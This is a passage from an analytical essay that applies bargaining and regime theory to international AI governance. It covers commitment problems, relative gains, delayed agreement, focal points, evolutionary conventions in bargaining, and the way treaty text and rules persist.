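To save the smaller deal, party 2 could promise to take only 4 from issue Y, which would leave party 1 with 12 in all. But once X is settled, party 2 can get 6 from Y and has no reason to accept less. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to a promise it will later want to break. Party 2 could also pay in advance. But at an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent loss of 1 a year is worth 20 today, nearly seven times what party 2 now earns in a year. Busch and Muthoo assume that party 2 has not saved that much and cannot borrow it.

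The change in bargaining power is what blocks the deal, since party 1's advantage alone would not. Suppose 8.5 of party 1's 11 points and 2.5 of party 2's 3 points come from issue Y, and a deal on X would leave those amounts unchanged. Party 1 would then get *x* + 9 in total, so it would accept any share of X above 2, and party 2 would gain if that share was below 4. Parties that start out as equals can also fail to agree if X is small compared with Y and settling it would put one of them far ahead.

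### What an AI leader would give up

Busch and Muthoo's appendix has an example that resembles a technology leader's position. Two firms make the same product. The leader spends 0.3 per unit and the follower 0.4, on a scale where no customer would pay more than 1. Each can spend 0.002 to run a laboratory that might reduce its cost per unit to 0.25. Two separate laboratories would each have a 0.2 chance of success, and a joint one would have a 0.3 chance.

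Sharing a laboratory would raise the firms' total expected profit from 0.1172 to 0.1201. But the leader refuses, because its own expected profit would fall from 0.08502 to 0.08497 even if the follower paid for all the research. If the research succeeded, both firms would have the same costs, and the leader would lose its advantage when they divided the market. The follower would gain about 55 times as much as the leader would lose, so a modest licence fee would persuade the leader to share, as Busch and Muthoo acknowledge in a note.

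A leading AI company could refuse to share access to its models for the same reason, even if sharing would avoid duplicated work or help others find dangerous faults. Issue X would be access, and issue Y would be everything the company later negotiates with the same rivals or governments, such as prices, technical standards and public contracts.

Inspection is a milder case because it does not usually let a follower catch up with the leader. The leader worries instead about what inspectors might learn and pass on. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection of its weapons partly because it did not believe American assurances that inspectors would not spy. Fearon quotes Nikita Khrushchev's reply to the American diplomat Averell Harriman: "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

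The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can compensate the leader in advance. This often fits governments and large AI companies poorly, because they can raise far more money than landless villagers can. But competition law may forbid rivals to share profits, and a government that fears for its security may not accept any sum. The conclusion would also be weaker with credible guarantees, such as a neutral inspector who works only on the leader's premises and would be prosecuted for passing on secrets. Such an inspector changes later bargaining less than a rival's own staff would. The parties might also settle both issues in a single binding contract. In the numerical example, the Nash bargaining solution would then give them 12 and 4, and both would sign.

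Someone has to enforce a guarantee or contract of this kind. Courts can often do so between two firms, or between a firm and a government that respects court rulings. Rival states have no such court, so the model probably explains their refusals better.

### Fear of a rival's gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco thought a similar fear explained why states cooperate less than they could. No higher authority guarantees a state's survival, and a partner that gains more from a deal may later become a stronger enemy. As Hasenclever and colleagues explain, Grieco argued that a state may therefore reject a deal that benefits it because it would help a rival more.

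Suppose a deal gives a gain of 3 to state A and 5 to state B. If A subtracts *k* times B's lead of 2 from its own gain, it values the deal at 3 − 2*k* and rejects it when *k* is above 1.5. Grieco expected *k*, the state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be low among close allies and between states so unequal that no deal could change their ranking. He expected it to be high between states close to war, and higher in security matters than in economic ones.

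Grieco tested his argument on the Tokyo Round trade talks of 1973–1979, which should have been a hard case for it because the subject was economic and most of the main participants were allies. The talks produced six codes on matters such as subsidies and import licences. Two of them, on government purchasing and technical barriers to trade, worked badly in the 1980s. The European Community stood to gain from both, but its members feared losing ground to the United States and Japan in critical technologies. Fear of cheating did not explain the pattern. However, the other four codes fitted his theory and its rivals about equally well, so his case depends mainly on the first two.

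Fearon doubts that even those two show what Grieco wanted them to show. A government may fight for a larger share of trade because it cares about its own high-technology firms, even if it doesn't expect its partner to use the profits to threaten it. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) similarly objects that whenever two states divide something, more for one means less for the other. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect the existing line along their disputed border. Goodwill followed, but India still got less territory than it wanted. Hard bargaining over shares is therefore weak evidence that a state would refuse every deal that favours its rival.

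Others accept that the problem exists but explain it differently. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face, not their preferences. Even a state that felt no envy could reject a deal if its rival might later use the gains against it. Fearon likewise treats relative gains as a commitment problem, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its new strength. The usual remedy for cheating is to retaliate next time, but the deal itself may have left the victim too weak to do so.

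The problem also arises only if the parties cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. If B can hand over 1 of its 5 points, both states get 4 and A accepts, whatever the value of its *k*. The political scientist Otto Keck concluded that concern with relative gains prevents cooperation only if the gains are indivisible, side payments are impossible and the parties cannot link the deal to other issues. Grieco thought institutions could help with this, for example by treating weaker members more favourably or holding regular reviews at which they can ask for corrections.

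Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, shows that relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. Suppose A and B make the deal above while state C stays outside and gains nothing. A falls 2 points behind B but moves 3 points ahead of C. If A worries about both rivals, it has less reason to refuse the deal.

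AI seems closer to Grieco's difficult cases than trade codes are. A lead in AI can have military uses. Very few states have leading developers, so Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less among many states applies only weakly. Dividing the gains may also be harder, because a state cannot easily give back part of what it has learned.

Even states that manage to agree on limits may be unable to make them very strict. In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), weapons deter attack and also help a state get its way in other disputes. Two states can save money by limiting their arms, but if they cut them further than what Fearon calls a "war constraint" allows, one of them would be tempted to attack.

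### Why a long future delays agreement

Parties can fail to agree even when a deal would leave their relative power unchanged. Each may prefer a different version of the deal and wait for the other to give in. In Fearon's 1998 model, how long the parties expect to deal with each other affects both this waiting and the difficulty of enforcing the deal later.

Suppose two states can split a benefit of 1 a year, either 0.7 to 0.3 or 0.3 to 0.7. Until they agree, each loses 0.5 a year. They discount the future at a rate *r*, so a lower *r* means they care more about later years. A state that gives in gets 0.3 a year instead of losing 0.5, so holding out leaves it 0.8 a year worse off. If the other state gives in first, the state that held out gets an extra 0.4 every year from then on, which is worth 0.4/*r*.

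At a discount rate of 10 per cent, this prize is worth 4. In an equilibrium with delay, neither state can be sure when the other will concede, and each must find waiting exactly as good as conceding. The rival's rate of conceding times 4 must therefore equal 0.8, so the rate is 0.2 a year. Since either state might concede at this rate, the average wait is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years.

Once they have agreed, each state may be tempted to cheat. Suppose a cheater gets *a* = 1.5 a year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends for good and both lose *c* = 0.5 a year. If detection takes a time Δ, a state whose share of the deal is *z* keeps its word as long as

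*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

For the state with 0.3, the right-hand side is about 0.51.

| Discount rate | Value of winning the better deal | Average wait for agreement | Slowest detection that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 1.25 years | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 4 | 2.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 5% | 8 | 5 years | 10.2 years |

Each time the discount rate halves, the deal can survive even if cheating takes twice as long to detect, but the states also take twice as long to reach the deal. An equal split would be easier to enforce, since the right-hand side would rise to 0.69. A state with a small share has more reason to cheat, unless it would suffer badly without the agreement.

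This delay is possible but not inevitable, since the model also has equilibria in which one state gives in at once. The model allows only two versions of the deal, whereas real negotiators can usually compromise between the two. In Rubinstein's model, where the parties can divide the benefit in any way and know how much each loses by waiting, they agree immediately however patient they are. Delay can return if they do not know how much the others lose by waiting, because a state can hold out to show that it loses little. In talks among many states, anyone who holds out also risks exclusion. When negotiations with Britain over the European single market stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own.

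Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for decades, which according to earlier theories should have helped them limit their arms. But in a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this gave it for little in return. Fearon reads this as holding out for better terms. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded instead that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach. The two accounts are hard to tell apart, because a government that expects a better deal later and one that wants no deal both reject what is on offer. Dulles's memo is some evidence for Fearon's reading.

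Trade talks fit the model more clearly. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the important concessions just before the American president's negotiating authority expired in 1967. In the Uruguay Round, they let similar deadlines pass while the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments fought so hard over the terms because they expected the agreement to bind them. By contrast, they often agree quickly on short-lived measures, such as a joint intervention in currency markets. A one-year arrangement for testing AI models should therefore be easier to conclude than a permanent inspectorate, other things being equal.

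If states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have little reason to bargain seriously. American and Soviet arms talks in the 1950s were largely for show. They became serious in the early 1960s over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each side could detect without visiting the other. Satellites later let each side count the other's missiles, and the two sides then argued about how many each could keep. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore see mostly disputes over terms, and may wrongly conclude that cheating was never much of an obstacle.

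### Four kinds of problem

Other scholars think the main obstacle depends on the kind of problem. The four types that Zürn ranked differ in whether states must watch each other, punish cheating or settle who gets what. Hasenclever and colleagues report a similar analysis by Bernhard Zangl, and the table adds invented AI examples to it. "Collaboration" is their term for problems like the prisoner's dilemma.

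| Problem | Monitoring | Punishment | Distribution | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | No | No | No | Two developers would both delay a risky release if each trusted the other to wait |
| Coordination | No | No | Yes | Two countries want a common format for accident reports, but each prefers its own |
| Collaboration | Yes | Yes | Less severe | Each state wants a limit on dangerous training runs but would secretly exceed it |
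| Suasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | A country attracts developers with lax rules and sees no reason to join a stricter regime |

A coordination regime can be fairly informal, because a state that departs from the common format does so openly, usually to protest against the terms. A collaboration regime needs precise rules and often an organisation that monitors compliance.

After the Second World War, the United States wanted its allies to stop selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. This was a suasion problem because the embargo at first depended almost entirely on the United States withholding its own exports, so the allies could keep trading without ruining it. The United States won their cooperation by linking it to Marshall Plan aid. East and West Germany solved a suasion problem another way, by linking the status of Berlin to trade between them. Each was content with the status quo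 on one issue and unhappy with it on the other, so the link gave both a reason to cooperate.

The type of problem may also affect how many states should take part in running a regime. Martin (1992) argues in *Interests, power, and multilateralism* that multilateral institutions can efficiently solve coordination problems but not collaboration problems. Within those limits, she expects powerful states to choose the institutions that serve their interests.

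The Tübingen group's study of thirteen issue areas supported explanations based on the type of problem. The group also used a data bank of East–West conflicts to examine how often the two sides reached agreements on different kinds of dispute. The researchers expected agreement to be easiest over goods that each side values for their own sake, such as consumer goods, and hardest over principles and over goods that each side judges by comparison with what its rival has, such as weapons. The results matched these expectations. This is some of the better evidence that relative gains matter, because it compares many disputes between the same rivals. But those rivals were two hostile military blocs, and the political scientist Arild Underdal complained that the researchers' explanations for the pattern were improvised and incomplete.

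Fearon rejects sorting issues into such types, because parties have to bargain over almost every agreement before they can enforce it. For example, a limit on training runs is listed in the table as a collaboration problem, but before anyone can exceed the limit, states must agree on how strict it should be and whether it should be the same for everyone. The four types are probably more useful for identifying which obstacle will be largest than for deciding which obstacles negotiators can ignore.

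### When interests are unequal

Models of cooperation often assume that all parties are alike, which makes the terms look easy to settle. If ten identical countries pollute equally, every plausible idea of fairness leads to equal cuts. Parson and Zeckhauser (1995), in *Cooperation in the Unbalanced Commons*, examine what happens when countries differ. In their simplest case, there are two countries and all individuals are identical, but Alpha has three times as many people as Beta.

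In one example that fits their model, Alpha has three people and Beta has one. Each person gets a benefit of *e* − *e*²/2 from emitting *e* and suffers harm of *E*²/20 from total emissions *E*.

| Stage | Alpha's emissions | Beta's emissions | Alpha's payoff | Beta's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody considers the harm | 3.00 | 1.00 | −0.90 | −0.30 |
| Each country acts alone | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
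| Highest total payoff | 1.15 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

When the countries learn about the harm, each cuts its emissions for its own sake. Alpha cuts much more, because three-quarters of the people it harms are its own citizens. Maximizing their combined payoff would then require Beta to cut its remaining emissions by more than half, while Alpha's would hardly change. This would leave Beta worse off than with no agreement, so it would refuse. Alpha could compensate Beta and still come out ahead, but Parson and Zeckhauser assume no side payments.

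Without compensation, the countries could agree on equal percentage cuts from the second row. Both would gain, but Alpha would prefer a cut of about 29 per cent and Beta one of about 23 per cent. At either level, the total payoff would be below its maximum. A rule that everyone can accept as fair may therefore produce less total benefit than is possible.

With more countries, some can cooperate without the rest. Parson and Zeckhauser model ten, with sizes based on the largest carbon emitters of the 1980s. Larger countries decide first, and those that join make equal percentage cuts. The largest two would cooperate even if nobody else did. The third would not join them alone, but the third and fourth would both gain by joining together. Each would then stay because it expects the other to leave if it does. Nine countries can form a stable group in the same way. The tenth does better by staying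 out, with a payoff of 54.2 instead of 53.7.

Unequal countries also favour different principles of fairness, often sincerely. Equal percentage cuts in emissions suit countries that emit a lot and can reduce it cheaply, while equal emissions per person suit populous ones. Japan could ask for special treatment because it already used energy efficiently, and Canada because it is large and cold. Limits on computing power for training AI would raise similar disputes. An equal percentage cut would preserve the leader's advantage over its rivals, while a single ceiling could remove it.

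## How do precedent and learning shape the rules parties agree on?

When several rules all look fair, parties often settle on one that somebody has used before. Two states might disagree about whether to limit computing power by equal percentage cuts or by a single ceiling. If the arms treaties they know best all set ceilings, each may expect the other to insist on one, and that expectation can lead them to agree on a ceiling.

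Oran Young similarly listed a salient solution among the things that help a negotiation succeed. This leaves open why one option becomes salient rather than another. The game theorist H. Peyton Young built a model in which the record of past bargains makes an option salient.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied salience in 1960 with simple puzzles. In one, two people lose each other in a large shop, and each must decide where to wait. Any spot works if both pick it. People often succeed because one place stands out to both of them. Schelling called such an option a focal point. It need not be better for anyone than the alternatives.

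*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* recounts that many later experiments have confirmed that people easily find focal points when they only want to match each other's choices. Schelling thought focal points also matter when the parties' interests conflict and they can talk. His argument applies to talks with a fixed deadline and works backwards from it. Suppose everyone knows that both sides would write "half" if they had to write down their final demands separately at the last minute. Neither side then has a reason to accept less than half earlier, so the focal point can determine the outcome of a long discussion even if nobody mentions it.

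Conflicting interests make coordination harder. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) starts from earlier tests in which such conflicts weakened the effect of focal points. There may also be several focal points. For example, equal percentage cuts, equal amounts per person and a single ceiling are all simple, and Schelling's theory does not predict which one the parties will choose.

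### A model of bargaining by precedent

H. Peyton Young's 1993 model has two large populations, which could be governments and AI firms. In each round, one government and one firm bargain over a fixed benefit:

1. Each side looks up a few recent bargains. The record goes back only a limited number of rounds, and each side sees only a random sample of it.
2. Each side assumes that the other will behave like the governments or firms in its sample, and picks the demand with the highest average payoff. This is its best reply.
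3. Occasionally a party demands something else, through carelessness, experiment or private conviction. The model treats all of these as mistakes.
4. The two sides announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the whole benefit, each side gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Economists call this the Nash demand game.

The parties pursue their own interests but never make a demand in order to influence later bargains. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, H. Peyton Young (2015) defends this assumption for large populations, where one party could rarely change the general pattern within a reasonable time.

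If nobody makes mistakes and each sample covers less than half of the record of past demands, the parties eventually reach a convention. One side then always demands a certain share and the other always demands the rest, because each expects the other to keep doing so. Agastya (1994) states this result compactly in *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes*. Any division can become a convention, so under these assumptions the model predicts very little.

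Allowing for mistakes narrows the range of conventions the theory predicts. If a party's sample contains enough mistakes, its best reply changes, and a new convention may replace the old one. Some conventions take more mistakes to displace than others. A convention is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the parties spend in it does not approach zero as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. When mistakes are rare, the parties are almost certain to be in a stochastically stable convention at a random moment.

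### Why the equal split lasts

Suppose the benefit is worth 10 and each side can demand 3, 5 or 7. The three possible conventions are 5–5, 7–3 and 3–7, with the government's share listed first.

At 5–5, governments expect firms to demand 5. Let *p* be the fraction of firms in a government's sample that demanded 7 by mistake. The government gets 5(1 − *p*) on average if it demands 5, and 3 for certain if it demands 3, so it lowers its demand to 3 when *p* reaches 2/5, or 40 per cent. Mistakenly low demands are less disruptive, because a government would raise its demand to 7 only if at least 71 per cent of the sampled firms had asked for 3.

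Under the 7–3 convention, governments get 7 and firms get 3, but a few firms may demand 5 by mistake. If a proportion *p* of firms do so, a government that keeps demanding 7 gets 7(1 − *p*) on average, while one that demands 5 gets 5 for certain. The government therefore gives way when *p* reaches 2/7, or about 29 per cent. This convention is easier to upset than a 5–5 split because giving up 2 means losing less than a third of a share of 7, but two-fifths of a share of 5. The 3–7 convention has the same weakness on the firms' side.

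With samples of ten, it therefore takes four mistakes to leave the equal 5–5 split and three to leave either of the others. If each mistake has a probability of 1 per cent, any particular set of four is a hundredth as likely as any particular set of three. This ratio grows as mistakes become rarer, so the equal split is the only stochastically stable convention.

The same reasoning works if the parties can make much finer demands. A side with share *x* will concede a small amount δ once mistakes make up about δ/*x* of its sample, so the side with the larger share concedes more easily. The most stable division is the one at which both sides need the same fraction of mistakes before they concede. If a party's payoff is some function *u* of its share, this fraction becomes δ*u*′(*x*)/*u*(*x*), where *u*′ is the rate at which the payoff rises. Setting the fraction equal for the two sides gives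 the condition for maximising the product of their payoffs, which is the Nash bargaining solution. The parties in the model don't need to calculate this product or know each other's payoffs.

### How information becomes bargaining power

These thresholds are fractions of a sample, so a party with a larger sample can see more mistakes before it concedes. Suppose firms sample 20 past bargains and governments only 10. Governments still abandon the equal split after four high demands, but firms would do so only after eight. The convention that gives firms 7 becomes the most durable, since it takes five mistakes to overturn, compared with four for the equal split and three for the convention that gives governments 7. If demands can be finer and payoffs rise in proportion to shares, each side's long-run share is proportional to its sample size, so the firms would get two-thirds.

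If members of the same population know of different numbers of earlier bargains, the member who knows of the fewest matters most. A party that knows of only two may lower its demand after one unusual experience, and the other side can then cite that concession as a precedent against the rest of the population.

*The Evolution of Social Norms* reports a test of this prediction by Edoardo Gallo. In groups of six, buyers each bargained with a computerised seller for 50 rounds over how to divide 17 units, and saw some of the seller's recent demands on their neighbours in a network. In one network everyone had four neighbours, while in the other one person had five and the rest had one. Buyers in the first network demanded about 10 per cent more in the final rounds than those in the second. The groups settled on a norm in 11 of 13 trials, but the buyers' share ranged from 9 to 14 units. Better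 information improved the buyers' terms on average, but chance had a large influence on which norm each group reached.

This result may be relevant to AI. A developer that negotiates access to its models with twenty governments knows the terms of all twenty deals, while each government may know only its own. If the contracts are confidential, governments that share them with one another could concede less. By the same reasoning, the government that knows least could weaken the others' bargaining position.

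Persistence within a single encounter can leave a party with a smaller share. In Agastya's version of the model, parties who together demand less than the whole can collect some of the remainder. If governments always collect half of the remainder and firms collect none, then with equal samples the governments end up with only about a third of the benefit. Governments expect to recover part of whatever they do not claim, so they lose little by lowering a demand, and a few high demands from firms are enough to make them do so.

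### Which mistakes do people make?

Parties who choose between whole contracts may get nothing unless they name the same one, whereas parties in the demand game who ask for too little still get what they asked for. *Conventional Contracts* (H. Peyton Young, 1998) defines a conventional contract as one that each side expects the other to insist on because it is standard and customary. Young's *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) treats the choice of rules the same way. People must first agree on which game they are playing, and if they name different games, they don't play.

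Extreme rules are fragile in this setting too, because a group that gets very little needs only slight encouragement to try something else. But if all mistakes are equally likely, the rule that lasts longest here approximates the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution rather than the Nash solution.

In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) objected to the assumption that people deviate at random. Employees who refuse the usual terms want better ones and don't propose worse ones by accident. Naidu and colleagues therefore allowed only deviations that would benefit the deviating side if the deviations caught on, and compared the results for three contracts. The percentages in the table follow from the formulas in their 2009 working paper.

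| Contract (payoffs to sides 1 and 2) | Product of payoffs | Share of one side that must deviate if mistakes are random | Share that must deviate if mistakes are intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 60) | 300 | 12% | 75% |
| (12, 20) | 240 | 25% | 71% |
| (36, 1) | 36 | 2% | 75% |

When parties make random mistakes, side 1 would abandon the first contract if just 12 per cent of side 2 proposed the third. Side 2 would have little reason to propose it, since it would get 1 instead of 60. The second contract is the hardest to displace and becomes the long-run convention. It is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it gives each side a third of its best possible payoff.

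With intentional mistakes, side 1 has to push for a better contract until side 2 concedes, and side 2 will not give up a payoff of 60 for one of 20 until three-quarters of side 1 insist on it. The first and third contracts are now equally hard to leave. But the easiest move from the third is to the second, and from the second to the first, so the process ends up favouring the first contract, by a small margin over the second. The first contract has the largest product of payoffs and is therefore the Nash solution.

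Intentional mistakes also favor the smaller population, because chance is more likely to lead a large enough fraction of a small group to hold out for something better. A handful of AI developers facing many customers might benefit from this.

People may also avoid mistakes that would hurt them badly. Under a rule called logit choice, a party is less likely to deviate the more it would lose by doing so. Hwang, Lim and colleagues analyzed this rule in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* and combined it with the earlier results.

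| Deviations allowed | All mistakes equally likely | Costly mistakes less likely (logit choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Any demand | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | A new "logit" solution |
| Only demands for more | Nash solution | Egalitarian solution |

The egalitarian solution appears when both changes are made, because the poorer side has the least to lose from a failed demand and so makes such demands most often. Under the logit solution, a party can even end up with less when its best possible outcome improves, because the prospect of that outcome makes it more willing to abandon conventions that already suit it.

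*A classification of bargaining solutions by evolutionary origin* (Hwang and Newton, 2014) uses a small game to show that the agreement two sides reach can depend on how many players each side has and how they make mistakes. The sides can agree on payoffs of (7, 5), (6, 6) or (5, 7). The second side would also like a fourth outcome, worth 10 to it and nothing to the first. If each side is a single player who avoids mistakes that would greatly lower its payoff, they settle on (6, 6) in the long run. If each side has ten such players, they settle on (7, 5). If each side has ten players who are equally likely to make any mistake, they settle on (5, 7).

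Hwang, Lim and colleagues ran an experiment with 100 students in Hong Kong to learn which mistakes people make. Each session had two groups of ten, who played a contract game for 200 rounds without knowing the other group's payoffs. More than 90 per cent of their choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 that were not, 83 per cent were attempts to get more, and players deviated more often when their best reply had a low payoff. Both patterns point to the egalitarian solution in the long run. But players settled on the Nash outcome in three of the five sessions and on the egalitarian outcome in only one. The researchers think the sessions were far too short to show long-run behaviour.

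In three pilot sessions where players could see both sides' payoffs, all three groups reached the egalitarian outcome within a few rounds. They may have applied an idea of fairness they already held. If so, a focal point from outside the game led them within minutes to an outcome that the model's slow trial and error might never have had time to reach.

In *A prospect theory Nash bargaining solution and its stochastic stability* (Sawa 2021), each party can take an outside option or give it up and enter the talks. A party that enters treats anything below the value of its option as a loss, and it feels losses more keenly than gains. A party whose share is barely above its option therefore resists even small concessions, but it also fears giving up the option and then getting nothing. If a firm's option is only slightly better than the government's, this fear can outweigh the resistance and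 leave the firm with less than half of the benefit. The firm gets more than half only when its option is above some threshold. Under the Nash bargaining solution, by contrast, a better disagreement payoff does not hurt the party that has it. Sawa's result probably matters less for firms that can return to their alternative when the talks fail.

### Few parties and a short history

The model fits best where many similar people repeatedly make the same kind of bargain. *The Economics of Convention* (1996), also by H. Peyton Young, applies it to which side of the road Europeans drive on and to contracts between landowners and tenant farmers. Young and Mary Burke studied several thousand Illinois farms where the landowner and tenant shared the harvest. More than 98 per cent of the contracts used one of three simple splits. Half and half was customary in the north, while tenants in the south usually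 got three-fifths or two-thirds. In one northern county, almost everyone split the harvest equally, although the best land was nearly twice as productive as the worst.

Custom seems to have given some tenants part of the value of good land. Equal shares would be reasonable if better tenants worked the better land, but then the best farms would have produced more than their soil quality predicted, and they did not.

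Agreements on AI have been few, and they vary in subject and form. In the example with a benefit of 10, suppose that one demand in a hundred is a mistake of the kind that can upset the equal split. A record of 20 bargains would contain the four such mistakes needed to upset it only about 0.004 per cent of the time, and even then a party's sample might miss some of them. Governments may never conclude enough comparable AI agreements for this process to matter. The conventions they follow over the next decade will depend much more on which came first.

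Governments and leading developers also know each other. They remember who broke a promise, and they can make an unusual demand today to set a precedent. Some departures from the model's assumptions have little effect on its results. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) added bargainers who anticipate the other side's best reply, and later researchers cite it as evidence that the tendency towards the Nash solution is fairly robust. *An Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Agastya, 1994) shows that when more than two parties bargain, demands based on precedent lead to an allocation in the core, which means that no group could do better by dealing only among themselves.

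In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) simulated 100 bargainers who copied successful strategies. When everyone committed to a fixed demand, the equal split took over quickly and lasted. It broke down for long periods once bargainers could also use a "responsive" strategy, which identifies an opponent's fixed demand and accepts whatever is left. Responsive bargainers do as well as anyone while all demands are fair, so they can become common by chance, and greedy demands then succeed. Diplomats who pride themselves on always finding a compromise could likewise make it easier for greedy demands to succeed.

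H. Peyton Young considered the objection that people often change their minds together, after a speech or a news event. In *Social Coordination and Social Change*, he showed that this does not change the ranking of conventions if each event moves only a small part of the population. His defence does not cover AI very well, because a serious AI accident could change every government's demands at once, and a single state or company may make up a large part of the population of bargainers.

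One advantage of having few parties is that conventions can form or change faster. *The Evolution of Social Norms* notes that in a village or small professional body, one respected person may be able to start a new norm. But such people also have more to lose if they fail, so they may be among the least willing to try. In *Bargaining with neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999), simulated players who bargain only with their neighbours and imitate them almost always reach fair division, and very quickly, while players who meet strangers sometimes never reach it.

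Who meets whom can also affect how many conventions form. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had groups of 24 to 96 people try to agree on a name for a face. When people dealt only with near neighbours, several local names survived. When anyone could meet anyone, there was more confusion at first, but a single name eventually replaced the others. States that discuss AI mostly with their allies may settle on several stable but incompatible rules.

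### How regimes learn

The bargainers in these models learn what others are likely to demand, but not whether a rule works. Members of an international regime can learn both, and scholars of regimes have concentrated on the second kind of learning.

Levy and colleagues distinguish evolutionary regimes from static ones. An evolutionary regime includes a procedure for revising its rules, as many environmental agreements do. A static regime lacks one and may break when circumstances change, though it can work well for a conflict that hardly changes, as the arrangements for Berlin did during the Cold War. A frontier AI regime that fixed its list of dangerous capabilities in the treaty itself would be static, although AI changes much faster than the conflict over Berlin did.

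The Montreal Protocol on ozone requires its members to review its controls at least every four years, using assessments by panels of experts. If they tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers, the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state can decline to ratify. Members can thus act quickly on new knowledge about chemicals they have already agreed to limit, while each state keeps more control over whether to accept limits on new ones.

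Someone has to supply the knowledge for scheduled reviews. Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and what to do about it. Levy and colleagues report broad agreement that such communities make environmental regimes more effective, at least when members put the rules into practice. They also expect the communities to help regimes learn.

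The standard example of learning shaping rules is the Mediterranean Action Plan, which sixteen coastal states adopted in 1975. At first, governments worried mainly about oil from ships. Research under the plan drew attention to sewage, factories and rivers, and in 1980 the states agreed on a protocol on pollution from land. The political scientist Peter Haas argued that marine scientists had gained influence inside their own governments and pressed them to do more. Algeria, which had suspected that environmental rules would hold back its industry, came to support the plan.

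The case suggests that experts can change what a government thinks its interests are, which sampling past demands cannot do. But a government that already wants stronger controls may also promote scientists who favour them, so influence can go both ways. A new protocol also does not make the water cleaner by itself.

### Borrowed text

Negotiators usually start from existing text. H. Peyton Young observed that people who write contracts usually take a standard form for the situation and bargain over how to fill in the blanks. Treaty drafters do much the same. The political scientists Todd Allee and Manfred Elsig compared several hundred trade agreements and found that, in most of them, the majority of the text was copied word for word from an earlier agreement.

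Borrowing from existing texts saves time, which matters most after a shock. Chernobyl created demand for rules on nuclear accidents, and governments concluded two conventions within months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subjects in the two years before the accident. Governments that want to act quickly after an AI accident could prepare guidelines in advance.

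Drafters of AI rules already borrow wording from earlier texts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The European Union's AI Act then adopted a very similar definition, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI used almost the same words. Each new use gives the next drafter another reason to choose that definition, because officials and lawyers already know it and a different one would need defending. Whoever drafts an early text can therefore influence later negotiations without taking part in them.

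Copying also spreads details that had a purpose only in their original setting. Otto von Bismarck created Germany's pension system in the 1880s with a retirement age of 70, which was later lowered to 65. Many European countries and the United States copied features of the system, including the age. In the early 1960s, American law changed so that people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with about the same expected benefits, but retirements continued to cluster at 65 until well into the 1990s. Something similar could happen with AI rules that define a powerful model by the amount of computing used to train it. A threshold that was a reasonable guess when it was set may survive in later rules because it is familiar.

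### When a poor rule persists

Parties that follow precedent can still move away from a bad rule. In H. Peyton Young's model, if parties get nothing unless they use the same rule, and every rule treats all of them alike, the best rule is the most likely to prevail in the long run. A bad rule is more likely to last when a party that keeps it still does fairly well after its partner switches, while a party that switches alone gets nothing.

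Suppose many countries test AI models and exchange the results. Two countries that both use an old testing standard get 4 each, and two that both use a better one get 5 each. If they use different standards, the country with the new one gets 0 and the country with the old one gets 3. A country should therefore switch to the new standard only if it expects at least two-thirds of its partners to use it, but should go back if it expects just a third to use the old one. Because it takes fewer chance deviations to restore the old standard than to displace it, the old standard is stochastically stable, although every country would be better off if all used the new one. If a mismatch instead gave both countries nothing, a country should switch to the new standard if about 44 per cent of its partners used it, and go back if about 56 per cent used the old one. The new standard would then be stochastically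 stable.

Harmful customs have lasted for centuries because people who abandoned them alone would suffer for it. In China, families bound their daughters' feet because a girl with natural feet might not find a husband, and imperial edicts against the practice had little effect. According to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, whose account appears in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, reformers succeeded within a generation by organising families who promised one another not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge changed what each family could expect from the others. By contrast, nineteenth-century France tried nine times to enforce a ban on duelling and failed each time. Even legislators risked their reputations if they refused to fight.

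Like the foot-binding pledges, a treaty can let parties commit to a change together, so that none has to make it alone. The Kyoto Protocol took effect only once countries with a large enough share of emissions had ratified it. A better standard for testing AI could likewise take effect on a fixed date after a certain number of countries had adopted it.

Such a threshold helps when all the parties would gain from the new rule and are only waiting for one another. It helps much less when a party, such as a firm that already chooses its own auditor, benefits from the old rule.

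## Why do governments and AI firms sign voluntary commitments?

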